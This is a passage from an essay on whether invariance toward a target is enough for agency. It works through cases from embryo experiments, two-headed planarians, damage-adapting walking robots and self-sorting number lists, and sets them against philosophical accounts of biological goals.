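Busseniers and colleagues accept this and ascribe goals freely. They adopt the maxim that a system's purpose is whatever it does, and suggest that we can regard even a single substance as having the goal of remaining in the network. The reactions that use it up are then disturbances, and those that produce it are actions. On this view, B has the goal of not dying out, and it fails when the total is too small. But the level that the network holds fixed, A = 5, is not the goal of either substance, so the account doesn't explain why that level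 in particular should count as a target.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas set a stricter condition in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. Several self-organizing processes, each of which would undermine itself if left alone, must be linked so that each supplies the conditions that support and limit the others. The antithetic controller alone would fail this condition because it doesn't build or maintain the cell that makes Z1 and Z2. The whole bacterium is a better candidate. Both judgments depend on whether the system maintains itself, not on whether it holds a fixed level.

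### A guarantee from structure

Of the three networks, the antithetic controller is the hardest counterexample to dismiss for someone who claims that invariance is sufficient for agency. They can dismiss the network of A and B because almost any change to its mechanism moves the level. The bacterium's resting rate also moves with its protein levels. The antithetic controller holds its target when someone changes the constants of the controlled network or the speed at which Z1 and Z2 cancel. Changing μ or θ gives it a new target, which it holds just as firmly. One would expect this pattern from an agent, but it takes only four reactions, and few people would call them an agent.

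The defender could reply that this is the wrong kind of invariance. The level X = μ/θ follows from subtracting one equation from another, so a mathematician can prove before any disturbance occurs that it will hold. An agent, by contrast, keeps its target by changing what it does. This difference seems important but is hard to state. In one sense the controller also changes what it does, because the amount of Z1 halves when the protein becomes twice as easy to make, though the rule that determines Z1 stays the same.

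Whether a rule has changed depends on what counts as part of the state, as it did with Ashby's homeostat. Biocircuits describes bacterial adaptation as a shift in the curve relating attractant concentration to tumbling rate, but if the state includes the methyl tags, a single rule applies throughout. A complete description of a person might also reveal a single fixed rule, so the defender can't require that agents lack a fixed rule.

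A change that violates one of the assumptions behind the guarantee makes a more useful comparison. The antithetic controller works only if more Z1 leads to more X. If someone rewires the cell so that Z1 reduces X, then when X is too low, the cell makes Z1 faster than Z2, the surplus of Z1 lowers X further, and the error grows, as it does with a heat pump wired backwards. Nothing in the four reactions can reverse the response. A technician who wanted the culture to keep glowing would see it fade, and could look for the cause, undo the rewiring or start again with another strain. Nussbaum's controller would also reverse its response in the simple systems it was designed for, but only because its equations already include both directions, whereas the technician can respond to a fault that nobody listed in advance.

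## Embryos and regenerating flatworms

Embryologists have altered parts of developing animals since the 1880s, and some of those animals have grown into normal bodies anyway. The target is easy to describe before the test because it is the usual anatomy of the species. Many of the tests are also fair, since an embryo that kept to its usual movements and cell divisions would have ended up deformed. Unlike the antithetic controller, an embryo sometimes copes with a change that its ancestors probably never met.

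### Killing a cell and removing one

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux described frog embryos in which he had killed one of the first two cells with a hot needle and left it in place. The other cell survived in about a fifth of the eggs, which gave him more than a hundred embryos to study. Many developed into half a body lying next to the dead material. Roux inferred that each of the first two cells forms its own half independently of the other, although he also reported that some half-embryos later filled in the missing side.

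Hans Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins in 1891. He put fifty to a hundred two-cell embryos in a tube of seawater and shook it hard for several minutes, which gave him about ten separate cells at best. A separated cell at first divided as if its partner were still attached, forming an open half-ball of cells. By the next day the half-ball had closed into a sphere, and the survivors became complete but unusually small larvae.

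The two outcomes differed mainly because Roux left the dead cell attached, though frogs and sea urchins also differ. In 1895 Thomas Hunt Morgan killed one cell as Roux had done and then turned some of the eggs upside down. In those eggs, the heavy yolk in the living cell sank, the cell's contents rearranged, and the cell could form a whole embryo of half the usual size. Eggs left upright formed half-embryos. In 1910 J. F. McClendon sucked one of the two cells out of the egg, and the remaining cell could form a whole tadpole.

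A frog embryo's cell can make up for a missing partner, but a dead partner left in place can prevent this, much as a hot cup of tea against the thermometer stops a thermostat from heating a cold room. An invariance test that keeps a system from detecting damage can therefore make the system look less capable than it is.

Driesch later decided that no machine could do what his sea urchins did, because half a machine is not a smaller whole machine, and he proposed a non-physical factor, "entelechy", that directs development. A simple chemical scheme of the kind that Lewis Wolpert made famous in 1969 shows that he gave up too early. Suppose that the cells at one end of a row of length L hold some substance at a concentration of 1, and that the cells at the other end hold it at 0. Diffusion settles into a straight slope, so that at a distance x from the first end

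c = 1 − x/L

Suppose also that cells become front tissue where c is above 2/3, rear tissue where it is below 1/3, and middle tissue in between. A row of twelve cells then has four of each kind. If someone cuts the row to six cells and the two ends re-form, the row has two of each. The slope of c adapts, doubling from 1/12 to 1/6 per cell.

Real embryos use several interacting substances, but the scheme helps to explain why some halves fail. A piece that has lost one of the ends and can't replace it has no slope. In the early 1900s Hans Spemann divided newt embryos by tying loops of fine hair round them. When both halves contained some of the region that would have formed the back, he got twins. When only one did, that half became a whole embryo, while the other became a "belly piece" of gut, blood and skin with no nerve cord.

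In other species, separated cells more generally fail to form a complete animal. A comb jelly has eight rows of beating combs, but each cell of its two-cell embryo, if separated, forms a larva with only four. Edmund Wilson reported in 1904 that an isolated limpet embryo cell that would normally have given rise to four ciliated cells still divided twice and produced them, although there was no body for them to propel. The cell followed its usual steps even though they no longer served their end, whereas William James's frogs changed their steps to reach the same end.

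Yet an adult limpet returns to its own spot on the rock after grazing, and adults of some comb jelly species can regrow lost combs. We can learn little about whether an animal is an agent from whether its embryo compensates for lost cells.

### Fewer, larger cells

The separated sea urchin cell had to build a body from half the usual material. Gerhard Fankhauser, in work he summarized in 1945, studied newt larvae with different numbers of chromosomes. Newts normally have two sets, but these larvae had anywhere from one to five, and he had produced some of them by chilling the eggs. Cells with more chromosomes are larger, but the larvae with extra sets had fewer cells and were about the usual size and shape.

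Kidney tubules are the best-known example. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) says a normal tubule has about ten cells per cross-section. When the cells are larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the same diameter. According to *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023), when the cells are huge, a single cell can bend around itself to enclose the channel.

This is a stricter test than shaking two cells apart, because the change is permanent and every cell keeps its extra chromosomes for life. The cells compensate by changing in number and shape. It is less clear what holds the diameter constant. If growth stops when a tissue reaches a certain total volume, a tissue with larger cells will end up with fewer of them without any further adjustment. The bending is harder to explain this way, because having fewer cells doesn't by itself make one curl into a ring.

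Other traits changed even when the anatomy stayed constant. Fankhauser and colleagues reported in 1955 that newt larvae with three sets of chromosomes, whose brains had fewer and larger cells, learned a simple maze more slowly than ordinary larvae. Whether development had reached its target therefore depended on whether an investigator had named the target as a normal-sized brain, which the larvae had, or a brain that learns normally, which they lacked.

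Some flatworms tolerate a less uniform version of the same change. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes species that reproduce by tearing themselves in two and regrowing. Mutations that don't kill the stem cells accumulate in these lineages, and an individual's cells can differ in their number of chromosomes. The worms still regrow the right anatomy almost every time.

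### Tadpole faces

In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Spencer Adams and Michael Levin reported an experiment that disturbed the arrangement of a body instead of its cells. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Many of the tadpoles had misshapen or misplaced jaws, eyes and other facial parts. The team marked points on photographs of the faces and followed them as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, the jaws and the arches that support the gills came closer to their normal shapes and positions, and the displaced parts moved in directions they don't normally take.

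If each part had simply made its normal movements from an abnormal starting point, it would have ended up in an abnormal place. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin suggested that facial structures somehow measure their position relative to neighboring organs and adjust it. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* mentions a similar case in salamanders, whose tails slowly remodel into limbs when grafted to the animal's side. *Constraint and diversification of developmental trajectories in cichlid facial morphologies* reports that briefly changing one of the chemical signals between cells altered the faces of cichlid fish larvae, but that later growth had largely counteracted the differences by the juvenile stage.

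Some deformed tadpole faces do not recover. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared two drugs that cause such deformities. They kept embryos in one drug or the other during early development, moved them to clean water, and measured their faces when feeding began and again when the hind legs were budding. The angle of the mouth was abnormal in both groups at first. By the second measurement it had become normal in the thioridazine tadpoles and more abnormal in the ivermectin tadpoles. One of the jaw cartilages also became worse in every ivermectin tadpole, and their eyes, which were normal in shape at first, became abnormal.

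Even the tadpoles exposed to thioridazine recovered only partly, since two of their jaw cartilages still differed from those of untreated animals. Jones and colleagues also counted a feature as corrected when it no longer differed from the untreated group by a statistically significant amount, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups had become the same.

Thioridazine may leave the face inside the basin of attraction of the normal shape, while ivermectin pushes it out. Some of the thioridazine defects were milder to begin with, which is consistent with this. Alternatively, ivermectin may damage the mechanism that corrects the face. Jones and colleagues found different nerve patterns in the two groups, and a slight rise in the activity of three tissue-remodeling genes only in the recovering tadpoles. These measurements don't decide between the explanations, because a drug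 that reaches the whole embryo can both push the face out of the basin and disable the repair.

A body's age also affects which changes it can offset. *Xenopus* tadpoles can regrow a lost hind leg while it is still a bud, but an adult frog that loses a leg grows a spike of cartilage. Human embryos can split into two whole twins, but an adult's heart muscle heals with a scar.

### Worms with a second head

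In all these cases the target stayed the same or the animal missed it. Experiments on planarians, freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece, changed the target. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* and kept the trunks in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighboring cells pass electrical signals, and washes out of the worms within a day. Of 593 trunks, 25 percent grew a head at each end, 72 percent grew a normal head and tail, and about 3 percent grew into shapes without eyes.

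The team first assumed that the drug had not worked on the normal-looking worms. Then they cut these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, and about a quarter grew two heads. The table lists this test and the later ones.

| Worms cut | Bath after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% two-headed |
| Treated, one head | Plain water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
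| Treated, one head | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Treated, one head | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% one-headed |

A two-headed worm never went back to one head on its own, no matter how many times the team cut it. If each cut turns a quarter of the treated one-headed worms into two-headed ones, 42 percent of them would still have one head after three more cuts, and about 6 percent after ten.

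Durant and colleagues looked for differences between untreated worms and treated worms with one head. In samples of five to thirteen worms, they found none in the activity of several head and tail genes or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. They did find a difference in the voltage across the cell membranes. In an ordinary worm, cells near the head are depolarized, meaning that their insides are less negative than those of cells near the tail. Treated worms that later grew two heads had a second depolarized region at the tail end. The dye used to detect it reaches only the outermost layers of cells. The comparison also included only treated worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't show whether the others lacked the region.

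Researchers can use the drug SCH-28080 to test whether the voltage matters, because it blocks an ion pump and makes the inside of cells more negative. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes earlier experiments in which the drug produced worms with no head. When two-headed worms were cut and then treated with it, about a third regrew with one head, and these stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms treated with the solvent alone regrew two heads.

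Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) quotes Levin, who led the research, saying that bioelectric properties can permanently override the body shape called for by the genome. The experiment supports this if "genome" means the DNA sequence, which octanol did not alter. Durant and colleagues allow that lasting changes in how the cells package and use their DNA may contribute to the effect.

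### A stored target or a second attractor

On a strict reading of the invariance test, the worm failed. Its target was one head and one tail, but after someone interfered with its cells for three days, it regenerated with two heads whenever it was cut. The two-headed worm resembles a ball pushed over the ridge between two dips. The surface hasn't changed, and the ball stays in the new dip because it can rest there too.

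Levin interprets the pattern of voltages as working like the blueprint of Flint's building crew. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the shape an animal regrows as the set point for its anatomy, and holds that experience can rewrite this set point without altering the hardware. If he is right, the worm passed the test, because it pursued the new target as competently as the old one. All 100 two-headed worms that the team cut again in water regrew both heads.

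The two descriptions don't exclude each other. A memory cell in a computer is a device with two attractors, and it stores something because other parts of the machine respond to which one it is in. *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, a Tufts thesis on the same experiments, uses the phrase "multistable anatomical targets", which combines the two ideas. We should therefore ask whether the worm differs from the ball in having a distinct part, the voltage pattern, that guides the rest of the rebuilding as a blueprint guides a crew.

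Some of the evidence suggests that it is. A treated worm can have an ordinary body and still regrow differently, so its visible anatomy can't determine the outcome. A drug that acts on voltage changed the outcome in both kinds of treated worm. Octanol also worked when the team applied it two days after the cut, when tail genes were already active at the rear wound. In six of ten worms, the activity of a tail gene then faded or disappeared.

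But the one-headed treated worms don't seem to store a plan for two heads. Durant and colleagues found that neighboring pieces of the same worm could regrow differently, one with two heads and the other with one. In their mathematical model, this happens because a body-wide signal that normally prevents random outcomes breaks down. If the model is right, these worms have a damaged blueprint, and each piece ends up with a one-head or two-head plan at random.

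If the target is stored like a blueprint, it should also be able to specify many different anatomies, but the experiments on *Dugesia* have produced only worms with one head, two heads or none. In another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol led to heads shaped like those of three other species. Over the following weeks, those heads remodeled into the normal shape for *Girardia*. Octanol temporarily changed the shape of the head in *Girardia* without changing the target, whereas in *Dugesia* it changed the form the worm returned to.

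Deer antlers are better evidence for a store that can hold many values. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a wound to one point on an antler can cause an extra branch at the same point in later years, after the deer has shed the injured antler and grown another. Something in the scalp must retain the location of the wound for months, and the wound could have been in many places. But the extra branch looks more like a lasting trace of an injury than a goal.

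The worms raise a practical problem for the invariance criterion. Once the criterion allows the target to change when someone alters the part that stores it, anyone defending a claim of agency can explain away a failure by saying that the experimenter must have altered that part. Someone defending the ball's agency could say the same, treating the shape of the bowl as the storing part. The exemption is fair only if the investigator identifies the storing part before the test and predicts the new target. The octanol experiment did not meet this condition, since the team found the voltage difference afterwards. The SCH-28080 experiment came closer. The team chose the drug because it makes cells more negative, expected it to restore one head, and saw this in a third of the worms.

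### Whether tissues have goals

Levin takes such results as evidence that groups of cells pursue goals. He describes an embryo as moving through a space of possible anatomies toward the normal shape, and *Bioelectric networks* says that less competent navigators would get stuck at local minima, as James's filings did against the card. The tadpole's jaw fits James's pattern of a fixed end and varying means, because it reaches its place from a new starting point by a new route. Levin claims that goals and problem-solving come in degrees, not that a jaw thinks about where it is going. He also claims that biologists can discover and use the goals of tissues, for example by rewriting a set point instead of managing each cell.

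In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson gives a related account in which reaching a target is not enough for agency. The parts of a system often conflict, so that what suits one part works against another. For Watson, a whole is more of an agent than its parts to the extent that it resolves these conflicts. This takes delayed gratification, meaning that the system accepts a worse state for a while to reach a better one, which a ball resting behind a ridge never does. Watson adds that this competence can belong to the system itself if it comes from experience that has changed the relations among the parts, and not from a designer.

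The tadpole results don't show whether embryos meet this condition, because every part could have moved in a new direction while still getting steadily closer to its place. A jaw that first moved further from its normal position, because only that route led back to it, would be evidence of delayed gratification.

The sharpest criticism comes from DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*). They argue mainly against biologists who say that organisms direct themselves towards goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They object that many different goals fit the same behavior. Whether a stem cell turns into muscle or dies, the outcome could be called its goal. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many different starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. Saying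 that a wound closes because the body has the goal of healing also doesn't help to predict when a wound will fail to close.

DiFrisco and Gawne would replace such talk with two established kinds of explanation. Natural selection explains why a body tends towards useful outcomes, and feedback between molecules, cells and tissues explains how it reaches them. They describe what others call a cell's choice as a system switching between several attractors. They attribute goals in the ordinary sense only to humans and perhaps some other animals with complex brains.

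Two-headed worms are an awkward case for both sides. If a biological goal is whatever past selection favored, a worm that regrows a second head does not have two heads as its goal, because selection presumably never favored them. On that view, it is a one-headed worm whose machinery has gone wrong. Levin would say that the worm now has a two-headed target. Someone who knows the worm's history will predict the next regrowth correctly under either description, so correct predictions don't show which is right. Levin's description suggested looking for a stored pattern and trying to rewrite it, which counts against the objection that talk of goals leads to no experiments. But a biologist who thought only in terms of attractors could have planned the same test with SCH-28080.

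In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne have attacked a position that many defenders of agency don't hold. Ball agrees that agency arises from molecules, development and evolution, and compares it to the melting of ice, which is real even though it consists of water molecules breaking their bonds. In Ball's view, natural selection gives organisms goals just as it gives them eyes, and nobody thinks that selection alone explains how an eye works. Ball also points out that biologists already speak of error correction when cells copy DNA, and that something can be an error only if there is a standard it fails to meet.

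This reply removes the charge of mysticism but doesn't explain how to tell which outcome is the goal, which Ball concedes is a good question. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda rightly requires a scientific account of agency to locate it among the causes at work in nature and show that biological explanations need it. Much current research explains biological processes without appealing to agency. For example, *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness* (2026) treats the reliability of embryos as the maintenance of an outcome or function despite noise and disturbance. But calling a process optimal requires saying what it is optimal for, so this approach also depends on a chosen standard.

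### Compensation is not enough

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a way to say what is missing when a system merely returns to an attractor. Like Bedau, they object that a system could never fail if its goal were just the state in which it ends up. Durant and colleagues define the target as the anatomy that, once reached, makes regrowth and remodeling stop. This definition has the same weakness, because a belly piece also stops developing eventually and so would count as having reached its target.

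Barandiaran and Rama are writing about the behavior of whole animals, and their requirements cover an action from start to finish:

- The goal must shape the action from early on. Someone who happens to find a banknote on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it.
- During the action, the animal must be able to offset disturbances, or switch to another strategy when an obstacle blocks the first.
- The ending must make a difference. After success, the animal moves on to something else. After failure, it adjusts, tries another way or gives up in favor of a different goal.

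The invariance test concentrates on compensation, which is only one part of this list. The goals also have to belong to a network of habits and activities that keeps itself going and would break down if too many of them failed. A robot that halts when its task is done does not qualify, because success or failure makes no difference to it.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake infants make when searching for a hidden toy. Infants of about 8 to 12 months watch an adult hide a toy at place A several times, and they find it there each time. Then the adult hides it at place B in plain view, and after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A again. If we judge by where the hand ends up, the infant's target was A. But infants look at the people around them more after a wrong search, and many find the toy at B after further trials. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict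 between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. An invariance test that scored only the first reach would not detect that goal.

Their requirements were not made for embryos, but they suggest what to look for. A recovering tadpole meets the requirement of compensation, and its face stops remodeling when it is roughly normal, which resembles success. The ivermectin tadpoles are more informative because they failed to recover. If their tissues had the normal face as a goal, we would expect them to respond to the persisting error, perhaps with stronger or different remodeling. Jones and colleagues found increased activity of the remodeling genes only in the animals that were already recovering. The tissue in the ivermectin tadpoles may have lost the means to respond, or it may not have detected an error. Restoring the remodeling genes' activity in these tadpoles could help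 separate the two possibilities. If the face then moved towards normal, that would show that the information about where to move had been there all along.

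## Damaged robots and a sorting program with faulty cells

Nobody yet knows what a tadpole's tissues detect about the position of its jaw. Robots are easier to study because their builders know every rule and stored number. Three walking robots from between 2006 and 2017 could still walk after losing part or all of a limb. Their methods differed enough that we can ask whether the method matters.

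### A robot that models its own body

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described the first of these robots in 2006. It had four legs, eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its task was to move forward, but nobody had told it how its limbs fitted together. It worked this out in a loop of three steps:

1. The robot moves its joints, at first arbitrarily, and records how its body tilts.
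2. The program searches for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It works with 15 of these "self-models" at a time.
3. The program looks for the movement on which the self-models disagree most about the resulting tilt, and the robot makes that movement next.

The third step saves time because a movement can't show which self-model is wrong if they all predict the same tilt. After 16 rounds, the program tests gaits in simulation on the most accurate self-model and has the robot perform the best gait. In 30 runs, the loop found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times. Two versions that chose movements at random found it 7 and 8 times.

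The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. It restarted the loop from its old self-model, and after 16 more movements the program had a new estimate of the leg's length. The leg was now 9.7 centimeters long, and the estimate was wrong by 2.2 centimeters on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimeters for the two random versions. The program then searched for a gait that suited the shorter leg. Scientific American reported that the robot originally threw its body forward like an inchworm and that it hobbled after the damage.

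This is re-planning, since the robot chose a new gait using information about its changed body. But the researchers had narrowed the problem by letting the program change only the sizes of the limbs in its self-models after the damage, not their arrangement. This suited a shortened leg, but none of the self-models could have represented an added fifth leg. The researchers also started the program from the best self-model of the 30 earlier runs.

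### A map of 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot for damage by giving it a large stock of gaits. Its task was to walk as fast as possible. Beforehand, a program simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged body and kept the fastest of each kind. It classified gaits by the fraction of time each leg spent on the ground, to the nearest quarter. Five possible values for each of six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds, and the program found gaits for about 13,000 of them. The resulting map lists a predicted speed for each of these gaits.

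When the robot senses that it has slowed down, it picks a gait from the map based on the predicted speed and how uncertain that prediction is. It measures its speed with a camera as it walks, then corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for a gait that leans heavily on a leg that is now missing, and the robot manages only 0.05. That one trial also lowers the predictions for other gaits that lean on the same leg. The robot stops searching when a gait reaches 90 percent of the best speed that the map still predicts for any gait.

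The table compares the gaits that the robot found with a standard gait designed by hand. The speeds are medians in meters per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg cut to half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

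The tests were fair, because a robot that kept to the standard gait almost stopped moving. For the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials.

It is less clear whether the robot kept its target. If the target was 0.3 meters per second, the robot missed it with all four kinds of damage. If the target was "as fast as its body allows", the standard drops with every lost leg, much as "the lowest point" moves with the bowl. The standard in the stopping rule also drops, because the best remaining prediction falls as trials fail. The result is clearer for a robot arm that Cully and colleagues also tested, because the arm had to drop a ball into a bin whose position anyone can measure. The team tried 14 combinations of jammed and misaligned joints, and the arm usually found a way to reach the bin within 30 seconds and ten trials.

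The six-legged robot never identifies which leg it has lost, although the corrected map reflects the loss. When its middle left leg was missing, the kinds of gait that kept a high predicted speed included those that used that leg least. Cully and colleagues describe both the simulator and the statistical method for correcting the map as predictive models. So the robot has a model of how fast its gaits are, but not of its body.

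### Arms that follow a local rule

Brittle stars are relatives of starfish, with five flexible arms and no brain. They sometimes shed an arm to escape a predator and crawl off on the others. Kano, Sato and colleagues trimmed or removed the arms of ten living animals in various combinations (*A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, 2017). Animals with one trimmed arm still crawled more than half as fast as animals with five.

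The team then built a five-armed robot in which every arm follows the same rule. Each arm makes small random movements and senses how the ground pushes back. If the push would help move the body in the direction of travel, the arm presses down and makes a stroke. When it has swung far enough, it lifts off and returns. If the push would hinder the body, the arm does nothing. A person sets the direction with a joystick. The team tuned the rule's constants by hand on the undamaged robot and didn't change them afterwards.

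The rule depends on where each arm and its neighbors are relative to the direction of travel, but the arms send each other no signals about when to push and coordinate through the body instead. When one arm makes a stroke, the central disc turns slightly, which increases the helpful push on another arm and triggers its stroke. When the team raised the robot off the ground, its arms moved at random. Living brittle stars also lost their coordination when the team fixed them on a raised stage, and recovered it as soon as they were back on the ground.

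When Kano and colleagues broke off the ends of arms while the robot was walking, it adapted within a few seconds. Its speed dropped significantly in only two arrangements, where the only arm that could push pointed in the direction of travel. *Flexible Coordination of Flexible Limbs* extends the approach to a robot with many more joints.

This robot adapts by changing which arms push and when, while its rule stays the same. Nothing in it records that an arm is missing. Ashby's homeostat also depended on chance, but it searched for a good setting and then kept it. The brittle-star robot never stops making random movements and doesn't store their results.

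### Numbers that sort themselves

The same question arises for a system with no body at all. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, treat a shuffled list of 100 numbers as a very simple embryo, whose parts have to end up in the right order from head to tail. Normally a single program sorts such a list by moving the numbers around. Here each number is a "cell" that moves itself by a rule. Two of the rules they tested are easy to follow by hand:

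- **Bubble:** a cell compares itself with its neighbors. It changes places with the one on its left if that one is larger, or with the one on its right if that one is smaller.
- **Selection:** a cell aims for the first place in the list. If the cell there is larger, the two change places, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the cell aims for the next place along.

A third rule, Insertion, lets a cell move only to the left, and only when the cells on its left are already in order.

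Zhang and colleagues then made some cells faulty. Faulty cells never start a swap. Some still move when another cell swaps with them, while others are fixed in place.

Suppose the 4 in the list 5 1 4 3 2 is faulty. Under Bubble, the fault doesn't change the result if the other numbers can push the 4. The 1 and the 5 change places, the 5 moves right past the 4, the 3 and the 2, and the smaller numbers then move left past the 4, which gives 1 2 3 4 5. If the 4 is fixed in place, the 1 and the 5 change places, as do the 3 and the 2, and sorting stops at 1 5 4 2 3. The 5 would have to move right and the 2 left, but the 4 blocks both, so they are stuck like James's iron filings against the card.

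Under Selection, the list can go through these stages:

5 1 4 3 2 → 1 5 4 3 2 → 1 3 4 5 2 → 1 2 4 5 3

The 3's target is now third place, where the 4 is. If the 4 is fixed, the 3's target moves to the next place and it swaps with the 5, which gives 1 2 4 3 5. If the 4 can be pushed, the 3 swaps with it, which gives 1 2 3 5 4. The 4 and the 5 still need to swap, but under Selection only the smaller cell can start a swap, and the 4 never starts one.

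The full experiments show the same reversal. The table gives the average number of errors left in a list of 100 cells, where an error is a cell smaller than the one before it.

| Faulty cells | Bubble, pushable | Selection, pushable | Bubble, fixed | Selection, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

With one pushable cell, Bubble always succeeds, because any two neighbors in the wrong order include at least one working cell that can start the swap. A fixed cell splits Bubble's list into two parts that are sorted separately, which usually leaves an error on each side of it. Selection's cells can jump over a fixed cell, so it causes only one error. Which rule is more robust therefore depends on the kind of fault. All three rules left fewer errors than the traditional versions, in which one program controls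 the whole list.

### Temporary moves away from the goal

Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", in which the list becomes less ordered for a while and more ordered later. They measure order by "sortedness", the share of cells that are larger than the cell before them. In their illustration, a cell cannot take third place because a faulty cell is there, so it takes fourth place instead. The list 1 2 4 5 6 3, with the 4 fixed, behaves in this way under Selection:

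| List | Cells smaller than the one before |
|---|---|
| 1 2 4 5 6 3 | 1 (the 3) |
| 1 2 4 3 6 5 | 2 (the 3 and the 5) |
| 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 1 (the 3) |

The list becomes less sorted when the 3 moves around the 4, and recovers when the 5 and the 6 swap places. If this is a real detour, it matters for agency, because Watson requires an agent to be able to accept a worse state on the way to a better one.

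But the same thing can happen with no obstacle. Suppose Bubble is sorting the list 2 4 1 3 and every cell works. Only the 1 is smaller than the number before it, so it swaps with the 4. In the new list, 2 1 4 3, two numbers are smaller than the one before, so sortedness has fallen even though the list is closer to its final order.

Counting every pair of numbers in the wrong order, neighbors or not, shows this. The list 2 4 1 3 has three such pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), while 2 1 4 3 has two. Under Bubble and Insertion, a swap happens only between neighbors in the wrong order, and it changes the order of only that pair. Each swap therefore reduces the count by exactly one, however many cells are faulty. The count also falls steadily in the Selection example, from three to two to one. By this measure, Bubble and Insertion never move away from the goal. Like a ball creeping downhill,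 they continue until they reach it or get stuck.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that a random walker also moves backwards at times, so they checked whether lists with more faulty cells backtrack more. Their index measures how far sortedness rises after a fall, relative to the size of the fall. For Bubble, it averaged 0.24 with no faulty cells and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For Insertion, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. They conclude that these rules backtrack in response to obstacles.

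The increase needs an explanation, but most of the index was already present without any faulty cells. Faulty cells also change which swaps are possible, so they may alter the rises and falls in sortedness without any cell taking a detour. Selection, whose cells can actually get round a fixed cell, showed no clear trend as the number of faulty cells grew. The traditional versions also scored on the index.

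### Would any local rule do this?

Zhang and colleagues define a system's goal as a state it can still reach, at least to some degree, when various things get in its way. By that definition the list has a goal, and they see "the beginnings of minimal agency" in their results. They also write that there is "no magic", because everything the list does follows from its rules. They find it interesting that nobody wrote a step for dealing with faulty cells or for checking whether a swap had worked.

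Their other evidence comes from lists in which some cells follow one rule and some another. These lists still sorted themselves, and cells with the same rule tended to gather along the way, although no cell can detect which rule another follows. In mixtures of Bubble and Selection, the share of cells next to one of their own kind peaked at 72 percent, compared with 65 percent in a control where both labels stood for the same rule, so the effect is modest.

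The podcaster Brett Hall criticized this work in the *ToKCast* episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026). The forum user vladiim, who found the criticism convincing, argues in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once each number acts by itself, researchers are studying a system of interacting agents rather than the familiar sorting algorithm. John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules, had shown by 1970 that such systems produce complex patterns. On this view, any set of cells that follow different local rules can be expected to separate into groups.

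The objection works fairly well against the clustering. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up points to an ordinary cause: Selection cells need fewer swaps to reach their places, so they arrive first. The objection works less well against the results with faulty cells. The traditional versions, controlled by a single program, also coped with some faults and scored on delayed gratification, so the change to local rules, which each cell follows for itself, can't be what produced those abilities. The choice of local rule also matters, because a fault that Bubble or Selection handles perfectly leaves errors in the other.

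In Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston suggests a more useful way to think about the list, which is to look first for an energy function, a quantity that the cells' local interactions reduce. One can then also describe each number as working out where it belongs, but Friston adds that simulating comparable processes, such as protein folding, doesn't require such a description. For Bubble, the number of wrongly ordered pairs is such a quantity. Someone who knows this quantity and which cells are fixed can predict where the list will stop without mentioning goals.

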